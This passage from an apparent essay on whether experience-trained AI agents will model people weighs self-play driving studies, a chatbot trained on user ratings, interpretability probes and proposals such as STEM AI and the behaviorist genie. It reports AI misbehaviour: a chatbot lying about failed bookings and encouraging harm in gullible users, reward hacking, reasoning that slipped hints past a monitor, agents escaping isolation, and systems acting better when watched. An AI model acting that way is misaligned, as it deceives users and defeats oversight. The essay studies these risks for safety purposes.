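The agent had evidently learned enough about other road users to drive among people it had never encountered, though it hadn't learned that they were people. Much of what it needed to know probably applies to any driver who wants to arrive safely, since all cars brake and turn in roughly the same way. The test was also easier than a real street in one respect, because the recorded drivers couldn't react to the agent's car. It measured whether the agent could cope with human behaviour, but gave little evidence of whether the agent could predict how people would respond to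 its driving.

Human knowledge also entered through the reward. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that GIGAFLOW needed nine separately tuned reward terms and randomly varied training conditions to produce natural and cautious driving. With only a reward for arriving safely, an agent may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. It may still do well among its copies, which all drive the same way.

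Cornelisse and colleagues explain why games like Go don't have this problem. When one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that keeps improving against itself becomes strong against any opponent. But drivers have to coordinate as well as compete. Suppose two cars meet in a narrow street and pass safely only if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. An agent trained with copies of itself will settle on one side, and either works equally well in training. If it settles on the left and then meets people who keep right, it will crash every time. More practice with its copies can't teach it which side people use. An agent that learned on real streets would learn this from the drivers it met, but its early mistakes would be crashes.

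If conventions contain so little information, a small amount of human data should be enough to teach them. Cornelisse and colleagues tested this by training a small network to imitate human driving from a little data. They then trained a policy by self-play, with a penalty for straying far from what the imitator would do. Each policy trained on about 63 years of simulated driving. The table shows how the policies performed in recorded human traffic.

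| Human driving used | Training | Collisions the agent caused | Left the road | Arrived safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with imitation penalty | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with imitation penalty | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | Self-play with imitation penalty | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 52 days | Imitation, then fine-tuning in simulation | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

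With half an hour of human driving data, the agent caused two-thirds fewer collisions. It also drove less aggressively, waiting for others to pass where the pure self-play agent squeezed through narrow gaps. The rate of safe arrival hardly changed, though, because it left the road more often. Even the pure self-play agent depended on people to some extent, since its training took starting positions and destinations from recorded human trips. The scenes lasted nine seconds each, much too short for trust or reputation to matter.

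Other attempts suggest that the reward has to encode most human conventions if demonstrations don't. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a similar way on a detailed map of a real city, but the policies did worse than GIGAFLOW. They traced part of the gap to reward hacking at traffic lights and the lack of an incentive to stop at stop signs. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to provide part of the reward, on the grounds that policies which simply maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

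### Singling out users who can be manipulated

A driving agent can do well while treating everyone on the road alike. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a case where an agent benefited from telling people apart. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

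In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned the trip instead, asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, users told it about harmful urges, such as returning to drugs, as they might tell a therapist. When users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

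In the experiment most relevant to whether agents model people, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept giving the rest suitable advice, even when the descriptions didn't say that the exploitable users were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

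A simplified calculation shows how small the reward for this was. Suppose the 2% of users who are exploitable approve only of encouragement, and everyone else approves only of good advice. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice pleases 98% of users, and one that can tell the two groups apart pleases 100%. The ability is worth only 2 percentage points, but training still produced it. Most of these conversations consisted of a single reply, so a short horizon doesn't stop an agent from learning about people when its reward depends on who they are.

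Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Steering users well still required messages that changed their decisions, so the filter stopped the chatbot from using its knowledge about people to lie but did not remove that knowledge.

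The experiment involved no real users, and training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to show any increase in harm. More important for Silver and Sutton's thesis, the chatbot's pretraining text included descriptions of gullible and dependent people, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for using that knowledge. An agent with no pretraining would have to learn from the ratings alone which signs in a user's messages go with which preferences, and nobody has run that experiment.

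### Reading models of people inside networks

An agent's behaviour can show that it distinguishes between people, but not what information it uses. Researchers try to find out with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as a user's age, from the activity inside a network. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes to read users' demographic groups from several language models after the users had introduced themselves. The probes reached 100% accuracy within the first half of each model's layers.

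High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks that a language model has a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a 2024 study by Chen and others, who used probes to read users' age, gender, education and social status from a Llama model with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only counts of short runs of words and letters in the users' messages reached 91% to 98% without a language model. The probes could therefore be picking up vocabulary that the network passes along. The result doesn't show that the model has no picture of its user. Finding out whether it does would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal these traits.

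A better test is to alter the internal information and see how the model's behavior changes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) isolates a language model's beliefs about its user, which may be wrong, and then edits them. Changing the intention that the model attributed to the user made it more or less likely to refuse the same harmful request. This is good evidence that the model uses information about what a person wants.

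The evidence on beliefs is similar but shakier. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and others gave two 7-billion-parameter models stories in which a character holds a false belief. Probes of the models' internal representations could distinguish the character's belief from what the reader knew to be true, and further tests suggested that these representations affected the models' answers, including on other tasks. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar information in models that also process video. But the survey also reports that Bortoletto and others found that representations of another person's beliefs shift when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter, while representations of what is true stay fairly stable. The belief representations were more reliable in larger models.

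All these networks learned from human text, so the studies show that imitating people can produce a model of them, but not that experience would. Researchers could test this by training a driving agent through self-play, placing a pedestrian behind a parked van, and probing whether the agent represents that an oncoming driver can't see her. If it does, and altering that representation changes how it drives, then practice alone will have given it a simple representation of what others know. If the agent drives just as well without one, even in long tests with varied traffic, that would count against the idea that capable agents need to represent beliefs.

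### When the pressure appears

Learning in the real world doesn't by itself force an agent to model people, since a laboratory robot can learn from its experiments without needing to know anything about people. An agent comes under pressure to model people when they affect its reward, and the pressure increases when they react to what it does and when its goals are long-term and varied. The table applies these conditions to several systems.

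| System | Do people affect the reward? | Do they react to the agent? | Are the goals long and varied? | What the agent must encode about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that improves one material | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Go program | Only as opponents | Yes | Long, but only one goal | Nothing, if it plays well enough against itself |
| Heating without messages | Yes | No | No | Which side of 0.4 the chance is on |
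| Self-driving car | Yes | Yes | Varied, but short | How road users move and which conventions they follow |
| Chatbot trained on ratings | Yes | Yes | Varied, but short | Which users reward which replies |
| Health assistant that advises a user for years | Yes | Yes | Yes | How she responds to advice, and whether she still trusts it |

The essay's health assistant, which predicts its future dialogue with its user, meets every condition. It would have very little data about any one person, so modeling her beliefs and goals would probably save it many trials. The Go program needs no model of people, even though they react to its every move. People's reactions give an agent a reason to model them only when its best action depends on how those particular people behave.

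The conditions describe what an agent needs to do well, but training can fail to provide it. Richens and colleagues note that if an accurate model of an environment can't be learned, no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in it. If people prove too hard to predict from experience alone, training may produce a poor health assistant with no adequate model of its user.

An agent that practises in simulation will model whatever people the simulator contains. In GIGAFLOW these were copies of the agent, and in the experiment by Williams and colleagues they were language models imitating users. Ineffable's agents would also model simulated people if their simulator included any, and would have to correct what they had learned when they met real ones. An agent that learned as Sutton proposes would model real people from the start.

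## What the thesis means for keeping AI free of human models

Some AI safety researchers would rather build powerful systems that know as little as possible about people, because a system that can predict human judgement is better able to get around it. Such systems have looked uncompetitive beside language models, which learn from human text. Silver and Sutton's thesis implies that developers could do without most of that text. But an agent that deals with people for years would still have good reason to learn how they respond to it.

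### Why some researchers want AI that doesn't model people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case for keeping AI free of human models in a 2019 post, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Kumar was then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their concern includes networks that predict which outcomes people will approve of, and they stress that approval is only a proxy for what people would want on reflection.

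Their main argument is about checking an AI's work. They imagine a system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers test it on made-up cities, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. If the system knows nothing about human judgement, designs that look good probably are good. But if it knows about human judgement, the designs may look good because it has learned what people like to see.

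Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.

If the system has learned what inspectors look for and gets 80% of its bad designs past them, the chance falls to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 53%,

which is hardly better than having no inspection. Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. Developers will reject odd designs and modify the system until its work passes, which also favours designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker. Developers might try ten versions of a system, whereas a system with a model of the inspectors could test thousands of designs on that model before showing anyone a single one.

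They also expect bugs to do less harm in a system that knows little about people. If programmers reverse the sign of an objective by mistake, an agent meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy people may try to make them miserable. A system that understands psychology well can more easily hide its activities and manipulate its overseers. Even if a system works as intended, an outsider could extort something from it by threatening what people value.

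Kumar and Garrabrant also raise two more speculative worries. A very detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, a possibility Bostrom calls *mind crime*. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them closely might contain parts with goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a small risk.

They acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult. It is hard to tell a system exactly what to do if it can't guess what people mean. Tasks also carry information about people, since a transport system exists to carry passengers and even an abstract puzzle reflects the interests of whoever chose it. For many jobs, modelling people may simply work best. They conclude that developers should decide early whether a system will model people and, if it will, model them very well.

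### The behaviorist genie

One design would allow some knowledge of people but limit its depth. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an advanced AI that understands objects and technology but models minds only in ways its designers have approved. *Genie* is Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and *behaviorist* refers to the school of psychology that studied what people do without discussing their thoughts. A heating system could qualify if it knew only how often an occupant opens the window, but not if it reasoned about why she believes the air outside is fresh.

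Yudkowsky expects this limit to make the genie worse at deceiving its programmers and less likely to commit mind crime. It would have somewhat more trouble improving itself, since it would also lack a detailed model of its own mind. It would not reason closely about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, which he fears could influence an AI that did. It might still be good enough at technology to change the world. But most of the work of making it safe would remain, and designers would lose some obvious ways of teaching it what people value.

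Yudkowsky outlines two ways to build such an AI. The AI could detect when a problem is about to require modelling a mind and switch to an approved model. Or people could build an AI that doesn't improve itself, from algorithms they understand, and keep its ability to model people weak. The first design needs a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a person, including when it models something that people partly affect. This is hard because, as in the heated room, "24 degrees fails on 30% of evenings" can be a prediction about the occupant without mentioning her. The second design would rely on people approving each new subject that the AI models. Yudkowsky considers an AI that proposes one new subject involving people each second, or 86,400 a day. At a minute per decision, reviewing them would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

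Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, raises two objections in a comment below the Arbital entry. He would be shocked if developers accepted such a large loss of ability for safety, unless they were very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed. He also doubts that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He argues that an AI that behaves well until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it, which will probably cause trouble in some other way.

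Christiano's second objection is strong against anyone who offers the restriction as a solution. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that a faulty system will do less damage if it can't manipulate people, and Christiano's comment doesn't refute that. But the restriction protects only the checks that people carry out. DeepSeek-R1-Zero fooled an automated checker without needing to understand human psychology, and a system without human models could cheat software just as well.

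### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a way to keep human models out of an AI by limiting the subjects it learns. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine what a network is computing, to check that it isn't modelling anything else. Hubinger expects such a model to be much less able to deceive people. He adds that it may be easier to keep it from pursuing its own goals, since modelling an agent such as a human makes a system more likely to become one.

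Hubinger doesn't think the restriction is enough by itself. A model that became as good as possible at STEM problems would probably develop goals that put it at odds with people, so safety would depend on preventing this during training. A model that thinks only about permitted problems could also build another model that thinks about people. He suggests either preventing any goal-directed search inside the model or making that search fully myopic, which would have the same drawback as MONA.

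Hubinger also argues that a STEM AI could bring enormous economic gains and help cure major diseases through advances in protein folding or nanotechnology, and that whoever had those gains might be able to invest heavily in making other AI safe. But it could not help make later systems safe in the way the other proposals might, because its own safety comes from not thinking about people, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. It could even do harm by making advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. He suggests having it work on technology that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, which runs a copy of a human brain in software. This seems at odds with the aim of avoiding human models, since an emulated brain would be an extremely detailed one.

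### How the thesis seems to help

In 2020 Hubinger left open whether STEM problems would be harder for machine learning than language. Since then, systems that learned language first have mostly done better. AlphaProof could in principle have learned from a proof checker alone, but its developers started it on human text and code. Leaving out that text would probably have made it weaker.

If Silver and Sutton are right, this handicap should shrink as agents learn more from experience. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that an AI trained in a *procedurally generated* world, which a program builds from rules, seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. The thesis gives developers a commercial reason to prefer such training and leave out human text, which would limit the agent. Christiano's doubt that anyone would sacrifice ability for safety would then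 be a much weaker objection.

Ineffable Intelligence's plan to train without human data comes closest to this, but nobody has yet built such a system outside games.

### People in the reward

However, the agents Silver and Sutton propose would still have human models. The health assistant and the language tutor would work with one person for months or years. Silver and Sutton want agents to use "human-friendly" interfaces, partly because these make communicating with users easier. They list 23 signals that could serve as rewards, and about half measure what people do or feel, including sales, exam results, likes, hunger and pain. Others, such as speed, distance and energy consumption, involve people only indirectly or not at all.

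Silver and Sutton's safety argument also depends on the agent modelling people. The paperclip machine can stop only if it recognises people's distress, and an agent that learns from years of feedback will learn a lot about the person giving it. Kumar and Garrabrant would keep this information out of a system to make it safer, whereas Silver and Sutton's plan for safety gives the system more of it. A single agent can't follow both plans, and a compromise may be worse than either, because an agent with a rough model of its user could know enough to mislead her but not enough to serve her well.

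Different agents could follow different plans, though. Silver and Sutton also describe agents that look for stronger materials or control a robotic arm in a laboratory, and these need to know very little about people. How far an agent can stay free of human models therefore depends on where its experience comes from.

| Source of experience | What the agent could learn about people | What it could be useful for | Evidence that it can train a general system |
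|---|---|---|---|
| Formal systems, such as a board game or proof checker | Nothing from the rules; a little from problems that people wrote | Proofs, software with proven properties | Good within one field. AlphaZero needed no human games but plays only board games, and AlphaProof started from human text |
| Physics simulators | Nothing, unless the simulator contains people or things made for them | Materials, machines, robot skills | Weak. Agents master what they practise, and the simulator's errors limit what carries over to reality |
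| Sealed laboratories | Which results people ask for | Alloys, chemicals, proteins | Weak. Existing laboratories work on one narrow problem at a time |
| The open internet | Most of what people have written, and how they answer messages | Programming, research, office work | Strongest, but only for models that first learned from human text. OpenAI's early web agents, which started from random key presses, learned next to nothing |
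| Daily life with users | Habits, wishes, trust and perhaps beliefs | Health advice, teaching, personal assistance | Almost none. Cursor's training on users' reactions has slightly improved a model that could already program |

No source in the table both contains little information about people and comes with good evidence that it can produce a general system. This may be partly because developers have had little reason to look for one, since human text has worked so well. There is evidence that sources with little information about people can produce narrow systems of the kind Hubinger describes, at least in mathematics. Such systems could still be useful, for example by improving an alloy in a laboratory.

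The boundaries between these sources are also hard to maintain. An agent could test drugs on cells in a sealed laboratory, but patients in a trial forget their pills, and some improve because they expect to. An agent that learned from trials would at least need to predict these effects. Isolation can also fail, as it did with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. An agent that escaped from a sealed laboratory onto the internet would find a huge amount of information about people, though it would struggle to read it at first if it had never learned a human language.

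### Human-like dispositions

Human text also shapes how a model treats people. Byrnes argues that today's language models are mostly kind because they have inherited the tendencies of the people they imitate. In pretraining, a model that sees the letter "a" come next in a passage becomes more likely to write "a" in that situation. Learning to predict a behaviour therefore also teaches the model to produce it, so a model that reads many polite replies to questions learns to reply politely.

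The agents Silver and Sutton describe could learn from watching people without coming to share their motives. Byrnes gives the example of someone watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. She learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that Ahmed wants some, but this doesn't make her want to queue unless she already likes ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to fit in with others, because, Byrnes argues, the human brain finds this rewarding in itself. An agent without such a drive could watch many acts of kindness and learn only what kindness achieves. Understanding other minds wouldn't be enough to make it kind, since hunters understand the animals they kill.

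Good behaviour that benefits the agent wouldn't reassure Byrnes either. He calls it a misconception that an agent that gains from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. The heating agent in the previous section, which did best by lying only on the last evening, fits his prediction.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument makes this awkward for Silver and Sutton. A language model gets its knowledge of people and its human-like tendencies from the same text, and a STEM AI would have very little of either. An agent that learned only from its users would gain knowledge of people without acquiring those tendencies. It could predict when a person will give in, but only its reward could train it to care about people.

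Byrnes writes that one could be "all-but-certain" that such an agent was only acting kind. He argues from how the algorithms work, and no powerful agent of this type exists to test the argument. He also claims that bad behaviour increases as RL contributes more to language models. R1-Zero cheated far more often than DeepSeek-V3, which is consistent with this claim, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of RL. Dogs, the essay's own example of learning from experience, are often affectionate, but evolution and breeding shaped what they find rewarding. Byrnes's point is that nobody knows how to write an equivalent reward for an AI.

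### Reasoning that people can read

Language models usually reason in human language, which gives developers a way to check them. METR, for example, could read the agents' reasoning and messages when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could find a more efficient medium for thought than human language, such as symbols or continuous quantities, and concede that this may make AI harder to interpret.

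Some loss of readability appears even in models that start from human text. Rewarding DeepSeek's R1 for keeping to one language made it perform slightly worse, so a developer who wants the best performance has a reason to give up some readability. An agent with no pretraining would not start with human language at all.

Reasoning that people can read isn't always honest. In the loan experiment, the model trained with ordinary RL got hints about nationality past a monitor that read its summaries. Losing readable reasoning would therefore matter less than it first seems, but even a partial check is worth having when an agent works alone for weeks.

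How much this matters also depends on the field. Lean can verify a proof from AlphaProof even if no mathematician follows how the program found it, and a laboratory can measure an alloy's strength without knowing why an agent proposed it. A plan for a city's transport or a patient's treatment has no such test, so people would have to understand the plan to judge it properly. If the agent couldn't explain its reasoning, they could judge the plan only by appearance.

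The loss is especially serious for STEM AI, because Hubinger's proposal depends on tools that can show whether a model is reasoning about something outside its subject. Researchers who look for information about a user inside a language model know roughly what to look for, because the model learned human categories such as age and education. An agent that had developed its own concepts might represent its overseers in a form nobody would recognise. Training on human data makes a system more likely to model people, but it may also make its models of them easier to find.

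### What people want

Human text contains a lot of information about what people want that nobody thinks to put in an instruction. A language model asked to plan a bus route has already learned from such text that passengers include children and wheelchair users. If a system had no information about people, an engineer would have to write such requirements down. If there were 40 of them and she had a 95% chance of remembering each, she would produce a complete list only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

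An agent could learn the missing requirements from experience, but it would learn many by violating them. A health assistant might find out that its user doesn't want to be woken at 3 a.m. only after waking her. This is tolerable for small mistakes she can report, but much less so for a medical decision. Starting the reward network from a language model's knowledge would avoid most such mistakes, but it would reintroduce human data. Kumar and Garrabrant propose that people turn each task into a precise problem that doesn't refer to human wishes. That works for a theorem or an alloy, but they admit it isn't obvious how to get from there to a good future for people.

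### Whether imitation also teaches deception

Human text contains fraud, propaganda, manuals on persuasion and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. On one view, a model that learns to imitate people also learns to deceive, so training without that text would be safer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the dangers of autonomous AI agents, from misuse to an irreversible loss of human control, arise from the way developers train AI today, which begins with imitation and increasingly adds RL.

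The chatbot that learned to single out easily led users may be an example, since it could draw on what it had learned about such people in pretraining.

But agents don't need human examples to learn deception. Programs that learned poker by playing against themselves bluff, because bluffing wins money. By trying different messages, the heating agent could discover that a false warning about pollution works. Removing human text would therefore delay deception aimed at people, and might make it cruder, but it wouldn't remove the incentive. Leaving out the text would help most in a proof checker or a sealed laboratory, where there is hardly anyone to deceive. An agent that deals with users would soon have the chance to learn how to deceive them, and it would lack the examples of honesty that human text also contains.

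### What Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab have said

Byrnes credits Silver with supporting the view that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver says that developing Ineffable's agents in simulations will help with safety, because people will be able to see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent beings. In the same article, Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Ventures, one of the company's investors, says he pressed Silver about safety. The company does not appear to have published a more detailed safety plan.

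Silver's test requires others in the simulation, so the agent will learn to model them. According to Sequoia Capital, Ineffable's agent could rediscover the greatest human inventions, beginning with language, which is of little use to an agent with nobody to talk to. If the others are AI agents, the system would learn about minds in general without learning much about people. This might preserve part of the benefit that Kumar and Garrabrant want, since the system wouldn't know particular human weaknesses. But it could still learn to bargain, threaten and deceive, and might use those skills on people once it met them.

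The forum post *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* also argues that developers can and must test whether AI is aligned before releasing it, just as engineers now test nuclear weapons and cars in simulation. But an AI, unlike a car, may behave better when it thinks it is being watched. Byrnes expects a capable agent to act kindly as long as kindness benefits it, so good treatment of weaker agents would prove little. A better test would put the agent in situations where it would gain from harming them and had no sign that anyone was watching. Ineffable would have one advantage here, because an agent that had never encountered human text or the real world would have less reason to suspect that its world was a simulation.

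Ineffable's statements about human data concern training, and don't explain how an agent that has never met people would learn what they want from it. Someone will have to teach it this before it can be useful outside science and mathematics. Ineffable would then face the problems of an agent that learns about people from experience, but with a system that was already very capable.

Oak Lab does not appear to have published a safety plan or said whether its agents should model people. Sequoia Capital describes the lab's goal as agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", though Sutton and Javed don't object to pretraining as a start. Any of their agents that worked around people would start modelling them early, while the agents were still weak and easy to correct.

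Sutton is less worried about the risks than Silver. In his 2025 talk on the Oak design, he said superintelligent agents would be good for the world. In another talk, which Byrnes quotes, he asked whether the fear of AI comes from the machines or from people's suspicion of anything unfamiliar, adding, "They don't even exist yet." Byrnes replies that Sutton already predicts what future agents will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and could predict what they will want in the same way.
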